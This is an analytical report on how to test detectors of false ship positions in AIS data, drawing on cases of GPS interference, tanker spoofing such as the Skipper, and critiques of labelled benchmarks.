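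The pattern also continued after the grounding. In October 2025 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which a multinational naval partnership runs for merchant shipping, listed Port Sudan among the places with the heaviest interference (JMIC (2025)). In April 2026 it still described false AIS positions near the port as consistent (JMIC (2026)). A false position that keeps returning for more than a year is unusually easy to learn, which helps anyone warning ships but can mislead anyone testing a detector.

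### The Strait of Hormuz before and during the 2026 war

Raymaker and colleagues found a sustained interference zone, which they place at Hormuz, more than a year before the war that began on 28 February 2026. They present it as proof that monitoring could have shown the danger in advance. That claim is fair about the location, but the data did not show the timing or scale of what followed. The zone's listed centre is near Abu Dhabi, more than 200 km from the strait, so "the Gulf" would be a more accurate label.

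Official notices from the intervening year show that interference kept rising and falling. In May 2025 it lasted several hours and was above normal levels in both the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea, according to a notice republished by the ship insurer Steamship Mutual (2025), which said JMIC saw no link between the two areas. In June JMIC traced interference in the strait to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas and noted that some ships in the central Gulf preferred to sail by daylight (*Update 009*, 2025).

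Interference was low again by mid-November. UKMTO (2025) maps it by counting commercial ships above 1,000 gross tons that report more than 25 knots, a far looser rule than the Georgia Tech limit of 60. UKMTO received only four new reports from crews that week and complained of inconsistent reporting, so crews' reports are a poor basis for judging a detector. In early February 2026, ships passing through Hormuz again reported more interference (JMIC, 2026).

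Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* reports that more than 1,100 ships had false or disrupted positions, in at least 21 new clusters, within 24 hours of the first US attack on Iran. That is about a ninth of the roughly 10,000 vessels normally in the area. Ships appeared at airports, off a nuclear power plant and on land in Iran. One large crude carrier waiting to load off Qatar appeared in six different areas in a day. A week later, on 7 March, Windward counted more than 1,650 affected ships.

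Several outlets repeat the figure of 1,100, which probably comes from Windward, a company that sells ship tracking. In an official advisory of 11 March, JMIC separately reported more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours, with several hundred vessels or other maritime assets affected. The figures confirm that the event was very large, but they use different units and cover different days, so they don't establish its exact size.

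Some of the worst consequences were compliance alerts against innocent ships. Windward reports that false positions at Assaluyeh and other Iranian ports set off these alerts at banks, charterers and insurers. A detector built to find hidden calls at Iranian ports would have wrongly flagged many ships for the same reason.

Traffic changed at the same time. Seven cargo ships passed through the strait in the 24 hours before JMIC's March advisory, against a normal average of 138 vessels a day. Missiles and drones were the main reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026). Some tankers also crossed with AIS off. Comparing the war weeks with an earlier model of normal traffic would therefore show anomalies even among ships whose positions were correct.

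The interference has fluctuated since. JMIC described AIS activity in the Gulf as consistently better from 15 March, and interference as sporadic and localised by mid-April. By 17 November, the interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

### An hour off California

The clearest recent case away from any war occurred late on 29 January 2026, on the approaches to Los Angeles and Long Beach. Haley, a former Long Beach pilot, and Goward, who heads the navigation campaign group RNTF, describe it in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (2026). Seven ships radioed the local traffic service to report GPS outages. At least seven showed position jumps in their AIS tracks, and at least one stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. One container ship's reported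 speed passed 100 knots. A tanker's briefly rose above 30 knots, enough to trigger UKMTO's rule but not the 60-knot rule.

The event lasted about an hour, the largest jumps lasted only a few minutes, and every ship reached port safely. The Coast Guard and its partners identified a GPS test as the likely cause, and Haley and Goward name one scheduled for the Point Mugu sea range as the best candidate.

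This small event is in some ways more useful for testing than the 31 zones. Aircraft reported similar trouble over the Channel Islands, and fixed government reference stations recorded disturbed satellite signals in the same hour. These reports and recordings, along with the radio calls, are evidence from outside the AIS data that the satellite signals were at fault. The Georgia Tech method would probably have missed the event because the jumps were too brief to form an episode.

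### What the study leaves out

The California case falls into one of four gaps that Raymaker and colleagues describe. Their method excludes small displacements, short episodes, periods in which many reports stay correct, and anything confined to one ship. It also excludes jamming. Each exclusion reduces false alarms but also drops some real interference, so they call their measurements a lower bound on spoofing.

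That reasoning holds only if the zones that passed the filters are genuine. A zone caused by a shared fault would make the count too high. The 13 corroborated zones are a reasonable minimum, but 22 is a minimum only if one accepts the grading.

The looser count, which includes any ship with at least one bad report, can also miss affected ships. In the Gulf of Mexico it includes 1,196 ships, compared with 13 under the strict rule, but both counts leave out ships displaced by less than the threshold.

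An empty area on the map is also weak evidence that no interference occurred there. Small zones were the first to disappear in the sweep, so interference is harder to detect where there are few ships. AIS reception is uneven, and the data cover a single winter. The 50 km grouping distance also assumes a transmitter near sea level. ESA reports that researchers traced strong interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system, and a source in orbit affects an area too large to fit in a 50 km circle.

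### Cases a test needs

A test of regional interference has to displace many ships together, because detectors of this kind compare neighbouring ships. It also has to count events, not just ships. The 200 ships that jumped in the Gulf of Mexico are one event, and a detector that catches it but misses ten small ones can still find most of the affected ships.

A detector trained on Red Sea data can learn that ship positions near Port Sudan are usually displaced, and then score well there without learning anything about how ships move. The test should therefore include interference in waters with no history of it, such as off California, and quiet periods in waters known for it, such as Hormuz in November 2025. The shape of a false track is a poor guide to its cause, since both interference and self-spoofing tankers produce circles and straight lines.

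An alarm is most useful soon after interference begins, so a test should include the onset. It should start in ordinary traffic, with the detector's settings already fixed, and record how long the first alarm takes and how many ships have false positions by then. At Hormuz, interference affected more than 1,100 ships within a day. Off California, an alarm that took an hour would have come after the event was over.

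If the detector's job is to find sanctions evasion, the test should treat ships whose reported positions were displaced by interference as genuine, and count each one the detector flags as a false alarm. The test should also hide some deliberate falsification among them. On 23 November 2026, AIS signals indicated that an Iranian tanker with no earlier track had sailed past the US blockade outside Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes it as an apparent fake. A detector that attributes every odd track in those waters to interference would have missed it.

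## Establishing which records are really false

A tester can score a detector only on records already established as true or false. This ground truth has to come from outside the detector, and usually from outside AIS. Mistakes in it affect every later result and can't be detected from the scores.

The invented example of 1,000 tracks shows how large the effect can be. The detector flagged 80 of the 100 tracks labelled false and 45 of the 900 labelled genuine, so the tester would report a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose that 30 of the 900 were really false. If the detector flagged all 30, it caught 110 of 130 false tracks (85%) and raised 15 false alarms on 870 genuine ones (1.7%). If it flagged none of them, its real detection rate was 62% and its false-alarm rate was 5.2%.

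Some investigators follow one ship and look for evidence of where it really was, which yields a few good labels. Others filter hundreds of millions of messages with rules and keep the anomalies they can't attribute to a fault. This yields many more labels, but what they mean depends on the rules.

### The Skipper

The best-documented single case is the Skipper, a 333-metre crude tanker that US forces boarded in the Caribbean on 10 December 2025. The US had sanctioned it in 2022 under the name Adisa. The environmental monitoring group SkyTruth reviewed the ship's track from the start of 2025 and found three episodes of false positions (*Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity*, 2026). ABC News' *Satellite images suggest seized tanker 'deliberately' manipulated location data* (2025) includes many of the published images of the last episode.

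| Dates in 2025 | What the ship's AIS showed | Evidence of where it was |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July, 16:34–17:07 UTC | Circling at an oil terminal near Bidkhun, Iran | Only the track itself |
| 5–9 July | A voyage to the north-west of the Gulf, near Iraqi waters | No ship at the broadcast position in a radar image of 6 July; at Kharg Island, Iran, on 8 July |
| After 9 July | To China and back to the Gulf | Images agree with the track |
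| 27 October–8 December | Adrift off Guyana | Images off Venezuela, about 550 miles away, from 30 October to 4 December |

SkyTruth attributes the half hour on 5 July to outside interference and the following days to the ship's operators. The evidence against the operators is good. The radar image shows no vessel at the broadcast position, although a ship that size should be clearly visible. TankerTrackers.com then told the analysts that the tanker was at a Kharg Island oil terminal on 8 July.

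The only evidence for interference is the shape of the track and how common interference had become. Interference is probably the right explanation, since a ship hiding an Iranian cargo gains nothing by appearing at an Iranian oil terminal. But the cause apparently changed within hours, so a data set with one label per ship or per day would merge the two episodes.

The evidence for the autumn episode is much stronger. ABC News verified more than a dozen satellite images showing the ship off Barcelona, Venezuela. Images from two providers appear to show it loading at the José oil terminal on 14 November, and Planet Labs photographed it there on 18 November. The New York Times and TankerTrackers.com also reported it at José on the 18th. Some of these reports may rely on the same picture, so there may be fewer independent observations than reports. Even so, the images place the ship off Venezuela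 for five weeks, so it was not drifting off Guyana during that time.

The accounts disagree on whether the ship was transmitting. According to The Washington Times (2025), public tracking data showed no declared position after 7 November. An analyst at the trade-data company Kpler told ABC News that the ship loaded with its transponder off. SkyTruth, however, reported false positions until 8 December. The companies may have received different signals, or one of them may have removed implausible reports. The same weeks could therefore appear as a gap in one data set and a false track in another, so a tester has to check the labels against the feed the detector will use.

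Records derived from AIS can also look like independent evidence. The Washington Times, citing the tracking site MarineTraffic, reports that the ship's last known port call was at a platform near Iran's Soroosh oil field on 9 July. That was the last day of the false July track, and the ship had been at Kharg Island the day before. The port call may come from the false track, and a tester who used it to confirm the track would be checking AIS data against itself.

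The three episodes probably do not cover all of the spoofing. Kpler counted more than 80 days of spoofing in two years, while the two 2025 episodes that SkyTruth blames on the operators cover about 48. The US government's forfeiture complaint cites further false transmissions in 2024 and 2025, in the Gulf region and the Gulf of Guinea, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026). A data set that labelled only the well-known episodes as false would mislabel the other days of spoofing as genuine.

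No court ruling has settled these claims. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia authorised the seizure on 26 November 2025, two weeks before the boarding, so the government had evidence before the press did (*In the Matter of the Seizure of the M/T Skipper*). Details of that investigation remain sealed. The forfeiture complaint is only an allegation (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude*). On 4 December 2026 a judge dismissed the case, ruling that the high seas are not a "foreign country", as they had to be for the government to sue in Washington (The Maritime Executive, *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026)). That decision did not depend on the tracking evidence, so it does not affect the label.

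### Four tankers in the Black Sea

Analysts went back over the Skipper's track after the seizure had made it famous, but in 2023 an automatic search found four much less prominent tankers. SkyTruth (2023) describes the search, in which the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch compares AIS with images from Sentinel-1, the European Space Agency's radar satellites. The program looks for ships longer than 80 metres that radar repeatedly fails to find where AIS places them. It picked out the Ginza, Tivy Gold, Katsuyama and Loura B, all 176 to 186 metres long. Between January and May 2023 they broadcast positions off Bulgaria and Romania, sometimes for weeks, while they were actually about 400 miles to the north-east, near the Kerch Strait.

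The Tivy Gold was missing from eleven radar images across two periods. Radar detected it normally before, between and after those periods, so the ship was not simply hard to detect.

The locations of the receiving antennas were further evidence of false positions. Shore antennas pick up 99% of their messages from within 50 nautical miles, but one at Kerch was receiving messages from the Ginza and the Tivy Gold while both claimed to be in the western Black Sea. This narrowed the Ginza's real position to a few docks and anchorages. A high-resolution image then showed a ship closely resembling it at the Russian port of Taman, where no AIS signal accounted for it.

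The false positions of all four tankers are well established, but their true positions are less so. The Kerch antenna went offline in late March, and nobody knows where the Katsuyama was for more than a month. An antenna at Novorossiysk received the Loura B, but SkyTruth could not find it at a dock. These gaps matter for testing a program that estimates where a ship really was, but not for testing whether a detector flags false tracks.

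The motive was less clear than it first seemed. SkyTruth initially assumed that the Ginza was loading oil, but its berth handled sunflower seed oil. Port records from Kandla, India, confirm that the Katsuyama delivered 34,500 tonnes of sunflower seed oil there. The operators may still have been hiding something, such as the cargo's origin. But "false position" and "sanctions evasion" need separate labels, because evidence that a ship falsified its position does not show that it was evading sanctions.

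The tracks also mixed true and false positions. On 25 March the Tivy Gold's reported position jumped from a false line near Bulgaria to the Taman dock, where the ship really was. Two days later the reported position left the dock and jumped back to the false line. A motion rule would flag both jumps, and the short true stretch between them would look like the anomaly. Each label therefore has to cover a stretch of a track, with a start and end time.

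### What a radar match can confirm

A satellite image can settle a case only if it covers the right place and time. *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, an earlier Global Fishing Watch investigation, began with nine Swedish navy ships that AIS showed on manoeuvres in February 2021, at positions the Swedish Navy said were false. Analysts found a pattern that distinguished these messages from real ones, then searched worldwide data for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels had matching stretches of track between August 2020 and July 2021. The analysts could confirm only 15 against images, because many of the tracks did not coincide with a satellite pass.

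For those 15, the analysts also checked periods when the same ships' tracks looked normal, and each time the image showed a ship where AIS placed it. The analysts therefore had confirmed genuine tracks from the same ships as the false ones. Testers need this kind of check to measure false alarms, but published work on false AIS rarely includes it.

The naval cases also show a weakness in antenna evidence. These ships had apparently not transmitted the false positions, and Global Fishing Watch suspects that someone generated the positions with a simulator and mixed them into the data. When an antenna far from the reported position logs a message, the ship may have been near the antenna, or somebody may have inserted the record. For the Ginza, the image at Taman supports the first explanation.

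If a radar image shows no ship at a reported position, no vessel of the reported size was there at that moment. The image doesn't show where the vessel was or who falsified the position, since a ship whose receiver had picked up a false satellite signal would also be missing. When an image does show a ship, it doesn't confirm the ship's identity, because Sentinel-1 gives only approximate dimensions. Two ships of similar size that had traded identities would both pass.

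An honest AIS report can fail to match a radar image because the two were recorded at different times. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) describes a typical matching procedure, which takes each ship's AIS report closest in time to the image, up to 20 minutes away, and moves the position to the nearest strong radar echo within 500 metres. A ship at 12 knots covers 500 metres in about 80 seconds and more than seven kilometres in 20 minutes. When the time difference is long, the procedure can miss a ship that reported honestly or match it to a neighbouring ship's echo. Estimating each ship's position at the time of the image from its reports before and after would avoid most of these errors.

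The procedure in that paper also treats AIS as the truth, because its purpose is to label radar images for training a program that finds ships. Ships that were not transmitting end up in the "no vessel" examples, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A tester who used a program trained this way to check AIS would be relying partly on AIS itself.

Satellites that receive AIS can give a rough check on reported positions without images. Spire, which supplied the Georgia Tech study's data, sells a service that compares reported positions with positions calculated from satellite reception. About 80% of the validated calculated positions lie within roughly 40 nautical miles (74 km) of the reported ones, according to Spire's *AIS Position Validation*. That accuracy would be enough to expose the Skipper's false position off Guyana, but not a false position at a neighbouring terminal.

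### Faults that look like attacks

Images are too scarce to check millions of records, so studies of whole seas rely on filtering. Park and colleagues give the clearest count of what a filter has to remove. They took about 966 million messages from 37,460 ships around the Korean peninsula in November and December 2024 and sorted the irregular ones by probable cause.

| Category | Messages | Ships | Share of ships |
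|---|---|---|---|
| Old reports sent again | 2,442,344 | 12,709 | 33.9% |
| One MMSI in two places at once | 976,820 | 144 | 0.4% |
| Implausible motion in what remained | 1,008,266 | 5,242 | 14.0% |
| – lasting, on one ship | 870,261 | 76 | 0.2% |
| – brief, on one ship | 115,513 | 2,157 | 5.8% |
| – shared by several ships | 424 | 134 | 0.4% |

The last row contains the 48 events that Park and colleagues call consistent with spoofing. A tester who labelled every ship with implausible motion as spoofed would have 5,242 cases instead of 134. Only 76 ships produced 86% of the implausible-motion messages. One of them reported false positions scattered over the same patch of sea on all 47 days that it transmitted, while nearby ships showed nothing unusual.

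Delayed messages can look like an attack even when every position in them was once correct. In one example, a relay re-sent a ship's report 57 seconds late with a new timestamp. The ship was moving at 7.1 metres per second, so it had already travelled about 400 metres from the reported position. If its next true report had arrived one second later, the ship would have appeared to cover that distance in one second, at nearly 800 knots. Park and colleagues remove a report as delayed if it exactly repeats an earlier position, speed and course while the ship is under way. However, SkyTruth found identical stretches repeated in the deliberately false tracks in the Black Sea, so this kind of cleaning can also discard evidence of falsification.

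Duplicate identities can look like an attack. When ships share an MMSI, the recorded track jumps between them, and a receiver that switches between true and false satellite signals produces much the same zigzag. To tell the two apart, Park and colleagues check whether other ships nearby show the same zigzag. If none do, they label the case a duplicate and remove it.

The label "duplicate" therefore means only that no other ship nearby had the problem. Nobody has checked whether two ships shared the number. The "artefacts" confined to one ship are unverified in the same way, so a tester looking for tankers that falsify their own tracks can't treat the discarded records as genuine.

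The events that remain are also uncertain. In Park and colleagues' example, two of three neighbouring ships jumped repeatedly by about 200 metres over five and a half hours on 2 December 2024, far below the 5 km threshold that Raymaker and colleagues used. The two ships' offsets were similar in size and direction, which suggests a shared cause, though Park and colleagues accept that this could be a reception fault. The South Korean military had announced GPS jamming in the area that November, so there was certainly interference during the period. But the announcements did not include the times and places needed to match them to particular events, so Park and colleagues could not calculate how many of the 48 events are real or how many they missed.

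The study found unusual reporting gaps on 65% of ships. It kept events as consistent with jamming only if ships outside the affected area could still be heard, which left 98. In one case, five ships southwest of Jeju Island went silent for 16 minutes while 356 others within about 150 km kept reporting. That excludes a failure of the whole feed, though a local reception fault is still possible.

Some errors have nothing to do with radio. Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets*, examined commercial records of Baltic tankers from 2012 to mid-2022. They found tankers listed as "moored" in the open sea, some at 102 knots, and 707 records from 2018 of tankers "engaged in fishing". The message format cannot carry a speed much above 102 knots, so those speeds are probably filler or corrupted values. A detector gets no credit for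 catching errors that simple cleaning would remove.

### Amsterdam and Kaliningrad

Winkel and colleagues built SeaSpoofFinder to search a live worldwide feed, and ran it from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The program first looks for position changes that are too long and too fast, excluding those that look like known data errors, such as a zero coordinate or a jump in exactly one compass direction. It then requires at least two ships to have jumped from within about 10 km of each other to within about 10 metres of each other. It tries every pairing of "before" and "after" positions, because the true end of a jump is unknown.

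The daily detections around Amsterdam and Kaliningrad both pass this rule, but Winkel and colleagues treat those around Amsterdam as probable artefacts and those around Kaliningrad as probable spoofing. Around Amsterdam, some ships appear briefly as far away as Africa before resuming ordinary tracks. Near Kaliningrad, the reported positions of several ships trace the same smooth circles, which fits the independent field observations there.

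These are good reasons, and the interpretation is probably right. But they rely on human judgement and outside measurements, so the program's output alone can't provide the labels. Frequent detections count as evidence of spoofing in one place and of a data fault in the other. If a tester treated all the program's detections as known spoofing, the test would penalize a detector for correctly ignoring Amsterdam. It is safer to record the uncertainty in the labels, as Raymaker and colleagues did when they graded their zones.

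### Who gets onto a list of known cases

A list of confirmed cases includes only ships that were caught, so it depends on how investigators looked for them. The Black Sea tankers were caught because they were large and kept up false tracks for weeks in waters that European satellites photograph often. A smaller ship with a false track lasting one night would probably have been missed. A few organisations also account for much of the published evidence. SkyTruth's *Tanker Falsifies and Disables AIS Tracking To Hide Entries Into Russian Ports* (2025) adds another tanker, the New Sunrise, with false positions in November 2024 and February 2025, but the investigators are again SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch. A detector that finds all their cases may therefore only match their methods.

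Satellite images are more likely to confirm long spoofing episodes than short ones. Sentinel-1 images any given place in Europe roughly every other day. If the passes came exactly 48 hours apart, a 12-hour false track would have a one-in-four chance of overlapping with a pass, and a four-hour track a one-in-twelve chance. A false track as long as the Skipper's, which lasted six weeks, would almost certainly overlap with one. The confirmed cases are therefore mostly long episodes, and a detector's success rate on them is weak evidence of whether it would catch a tanker that needs to hide for only one night.

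Other evidence can fill some of the gaps. Kpler's Matt Smith told Scientific American that officials can also get information from port agents, ship brokers and lists of ships due to load. These sources do not depend on a satellite pass, but they mostly cover ports where someone is willing to share information.

False records are harder to identify when nobody has questioned them. The simulated port calls at Khor al Zubair looked like ordinary voyages, and Global Fishing Watch cited the false naval tracks as an example of positions that look real at first glance. Such tracks end up in the "normal" data by default, and labelling by motion rules does not remove them.

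A tester can at least estimate how many false tracks remain in the "normal" set by drawing tracks from it at random and comparing them with satellite images. If 300 checked tracks all prove genuine, the share of false ones is probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number checked). This estimate covers only tracks that a satellite happened to photograph, and radar images would not reveal traded identities. In the 1,000-track example, a 1% share would mean about nine false tracks among the 900, which would put the real detection rate between 73% and 82%.

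## Testing on a fixed labelled data set

Once a tester has records labelled true or false, the simplest test is a static benchmark, a fixed labelled data set for scoring and comparing detectors. The builder cuts AIS tracks into windows of equal length, labels each window or each report in it, and sets part of the data aside. Detectors train on the rest, often on normal tracks only, then score every item in the reserved part. The tester compares those scores with the labels, usually by computing AUROC and AUPRC.

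There is a strong case for this kind of test. The data do not change, so anyone can repeat the test and get the same result, apart from random variation in training. The test also takes little computing time. In *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance*, Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues (2023) ran 5.4 million samples through their model in under seven minutes on one machine. A developer can therefore rerun the test after every change and find out immediately when a new version is worse.

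A fixed labelled data set also makes comparison fair, because every detector is tested on the same cases. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), who criticise current benchmarks in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, accept that a common collection guards against cherry-picking. Bernabé and colleagues note that no shared labelled data set exists for deliberate AIS shutdown, which makes it very difficult to compare methods fairly.

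None of this helps if the labels measure the wrong thing, and in AIS research they quite often have.

### Labels computed from the input

Singh and Heymann (2020), in *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data*, trained a small neural network to detect ships that had switched off their AIS. They collected three days of messages from 228 vessels through a station at Rostock, on the German Baltic coast, and kept only ships moving faster than 3 knots. They cut the tracks into two-minute windows of 60 two-second slots and put a dummy value in each slot without a message. They labelled a window an anomaly if at least 54 empty slots followed the first message.

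Only 1,875 real windows met that rule. To balance the data, they made another 132,352 by taking real messages and leaving the 59 slots after each one empty. Over ten runs, the network made 37 mistakes in more than a million classifications.

That score is almost no evidence that the network can detect transponder shutdown. The label is a count of empty slots, and the network receives those slots as input, so one line of code that counted them would have scored 100%. Labels like these are circular because a rule computes them from the same data that the detector receives, so the score measures how well the detector has copied the rule. Nobody knew which of the 228 ships, if any, had switched off a transponder.

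Singh and Heymann also tried to separate deliberate silence from lost reception. They labelled a silent window as an outage if the ship was more than 40 nautical miles from Rostock, gave the network that distance as an extra input, and reported 99.9% accuracy. The errors fell mainly near the 40-mile line. Because the label depends only on distance, it counts switching off AIS at 45 miles as an outage and losing signal at 30 miles as deliberate silence.

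The split between training and validation data is a smaller problem. A new window starts at every message, so neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, and a random split puts near-copies in both sets. This would have raised the score even if the labels had been sound.

A tester can check for circular labels by writing the simplest rule that might reproduce them and scoring it on the same data. If the rule scores as well as the detector, the benchmark results do not justify using the detector.

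### When the label is sound but answers another question

Bernabé and colleagues avoided circular labels. They had about four billion messages that Norwegian satellites collected in 2020, but no record of which ships had switched off their AIS. So they trained a network to predict from a ship's last 25 messages whether another would arrive within ten minutes, which they could check in the data. The answer lies outside the input, so the network cannot simply copy it. The network was between 99.5% and 99.8% accurate on data with equal numbers of tracks that did and did not continue.

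The system raises an alarm when the network predicts a message and none arrives. It raised 8,868 alarms among 2.25 million tracks that went quiet. Bernabé and colleagues could not determine how many of these alarms were shutdowns and how many were the network's errors. They state that accurate prediction of the next message does not guarantee detection of deliberate shutdowns.

High accuracy and useful alarms can conflict. Each alarm counts as a wrong prediction in the accuracy figure, so a network with 100% accuracy would never raise one. If some ships always went silent at the same place, a network that learned this pattern would become more accurate but would stop flagging those silences.

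Outside evidence supports some of the alarms. One cluster came from about 50 fishing vessels that each disappeared 10 to 20 times during 2020 beside Argentina's exclusive economic zone, sometimes for days. The conservation group Oceana described the same practice in a 2021 report. This evidence doesn't show how many shutdowns the system missed. Bernabé and colleagues add that illegal activity that perfectly imitates ordinary behaviour would be very hard to detect.

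### A 2026 benchmark with 16 detectors

Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) inserted anomalies into real data rather than looking for existing ones, so they know exactly which reports are altered. They presented this benchmark at KDD, a large data-mining conference, in *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*.

The labelled data set comes from public ship tracks off Western Australia from 2018 to 2020. It includes only cargo ships and tankers, because fishing and passenger vessels move too irregularly for the equations used to create the anomalies. The tracks were cut into windows of 12 or 24 steps of about an hour each. A language model rated how suitable each step was for an anomaly, and fixed equations then inserted the anomalies and assigned the labels.

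There are three kinds of anomaly. In a position spike, single positions move sideways by a few times the track's usual scatter, while speed and course do not change. In a route deviation, speed and course change over several consecutive steps, so the ship drifts off its path and then returns. A close approach leaves the real ship's track unchanged and adds an invented ship that passes within 0.1 to 0.3 nautical miles of the real one.

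Hwang and colleagues tested eight anomaly detectors of various ages and eight forecasting models. The forecasting models predict a track, and the size of the prediction error is the anomaly score. The table gives the best result for each kind of anomaly in 12-step windows, with 5% of windows altered.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
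| Position spike | Informer | 0.546 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
| Route deviation | Transformer | 0.944 | 0.288 | 0.024 | 0.389 |
| Close approach | Anomaly Transformer | 0.754 | 0.079 | 0.023 | 0.161 |

The spread in scores is the most useful result, because a single average over the three kinds of anomaly would describe none of them. No detector was best throughout. The Anomaly Transformer was best on close approaches in 12-step windows, but its score fell to 0.499 in 24-step windows, which is no better than guessing. On route deviations it scored only 0.547, while a plain transformer scored 0.944.

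The detectors probably scored low on position spikes largely because the spikes were small relative to the track's own scatter. The Skipper's false positions and the jumps in the Gulf of Mexico were far larger, so a score of 0.546 on these spikes is no evidence that the detectors would miss errors like those.

The close approaches have a different weakness. Hwang and colleagues label both ships' reports as anomalous, although the real ship's track is unchanged. A detector that examines one track at a time can therefore find evidence of the anomaly only in the invented ship's track, and it may be recognising how the benchmark generates tracks. When Hwang and colleagues gave one forecasting model the differences between the two ships' movements, its best F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.42. They trained that version on labelled anomalies, so its score is not comparable with those in the table, but the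 added input clearly mattered a great deal.

### Why "best F1" is an upper bound

F1 combines precision $P$ and detection rate $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. It depends on the alarm threshold. Hwang and colleagues tried every threshold on the labelled test data and reported the highest F1, which they describe as an upper bound. A coast guard has to choose its threshold in advance, without labels for future traffic, so it will at best match this figure and will usually fall short.

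The 12-step test set for route deviations contains 2,754 altered reports and 110,574 unaltered ones. The detector has an AUROC of 0.944, but its F1 is at most 0.389, reached at the best threshold. If precision and detection rate were equal at that threshold, the detector would find about 1,070 altered reports, miss about 1,680 and raise about 1,680 false alarms.

The result would be worse with rarer anomalies. When Hwang and colleagues altered 1% of windows instead of 5%, the best AUPRC for route deviations in 12-step windows fell from 0.288 to 0.055. The user would face many more false alarms for each real case. The detector did not necessarily get worse at ranking, because random guessing would also score lower at 1%.

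### Why rarity missed most of the anomalies

Many detectors assume that anomalous records are statistically rare. Hwang and colleagues tested this by ranking the reports by rarity and counting how many of the altered ones appeared near the top. The rarest 5% of reports contained 23% of the route deviations, but only 3.3% of the position spikes and 4.4% of the close approaches. The rarest half contained 44% of the spikes, fewer than a random half would.

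A position moved slightly sideways is still in water that ships commonly use, and the speed and course reported with it are ordinary. A close approach depends on the relation between two ships, and each ship alone may be doing something common. A simulated voyage imitates common traffic on purpose, so its values should also look ordinary. Route deviations change speed and course, so they produce values that stand out.

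This comparison is a good argument against using rarity as a label, as many earlier studies did. It is weaker evidence that the new labels are right, because it takes the benchmark's own anomalies as the standard. Hwang and colleagues asked five researchers at a Korean ship-research institute to rate 30 examples of each kind of anomaly. The panel judged 77% of the spikes, 83% of the route deviations and all the close approaches operationally plausible, though it found half of the close approaches too severe. The institute also funded the work and employs one of the paper's authors, so the panel was not fully independent.

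### How the anomalies compare with documented cases

Position spikes are the benchmark's closest match to satellite-navigation interference, but they move points on one ship's track at a time, whereas interference usually displaces neighbouring ships together. A detector that compares neighbouring ships would therefore have no advantage on the benchmark. The benchmark also contains nothing like the patterns Winkel and colleagues found, in which false positions moved between several circles around Moscow, Kaliningrad and the Black Sea, and between several fixed points near Murmansk.

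A route deviation represents a real ship making an odd manoeuvre. The AIS record is assumed to be accurate and the behaviour unusual, which is the reverse of the Skipper's case. Close approaches are a poor match for hidden oil transfers at sea, because these anomalies last at most three hours and a tanker that falsifies its position to hide a transfer removes the meeting from the AIS data.

None of the three is a complete, plausible false voyage like the simulated port calls at Khor al Zubair. The benchmark also contains no frozen positions, exchanged identities or transmission gaps. Hwang and colleagues built it mainly for safety and traffic management, and they say that it covers a restricted subset of real anomalies. These omissions are therefore not a fault in their work, but a company would be wrong to quote the 0.944 as evidence that its product finds sanctioned tankers.

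In *AIS-LLM*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) made their labels in a similar way, by altering position, heading or speed within set limits in normal tracks near the Greek port of Piraeus. Their system, also called AIS-LLM, combines a language model with a model of ship tracks to predict routes, estimate collision risk and detect anomalies. It detected 44% of the altered cases, and 66% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 0.53 against 0.48 for the best rival. The F1 cannot be compared with the 0.389 above, because the anomalies, the units counted and the share of altered data all differ.

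Before adding their own anomalies, Park, Jung and colleagues deleted every message with a speed above 30 knots, all messages from moored ships, and all positions within a nautical mile of the coast. This cleaning is reasonable for predicting routes, but it removes much of the evidence that UKMTO's 25-knot rule for finding interference depends on. It would also remove the records of a tanker's false call at a berth. A detector can therefore score well on such data without being tested on the records that real interference and falsification produce.

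### False voyages among the normal tracks

A benchmark also needs tracks that count as normal. Hwang and colleagues treat the unaltered Australian tracks as normal, which is probably harmless off Western Australia. Doing the same would be risky at Khor al Zubair, where nearly half the voyages in early 2025 were probably simulated. A model of normal traffic trained on that port's data may learn simulated voyages as part of the usual pattern and give later ones low anomaly scores. If the test labels also count such voyages as normal, the detector would score better on the benchmark by ignoring them.

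This is an inference, because the studies of contaminated training data below used other kinds of time series, not simulated voyages, and their results differ.

*IMPACT* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers moved some of the test anomalies into the training data, at rates from 2% to 10%. Detection by the competing methods got steadily worse as the rate rose. Those methods treat unlabelled training data as normal, so they learned to accept anything similar in the test. (The paper proposes a rival method, so its authors had an interest in that result.)

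By contrast, the detector in *COMET* (2026) held up on four of five data sets when synthetic anomalies were put into 5%, 10% and 25% of the training steps. The paper explains that the anomalies were sparse and varied, so they had little effect on what the model learned as normal. That is not reassuring for the port, where simulated calls resemble each other and their share may be about twice the highest that COMET tested. The experiment in IMPACT, where the training and test anomalies were alike, seems the closer parallel.

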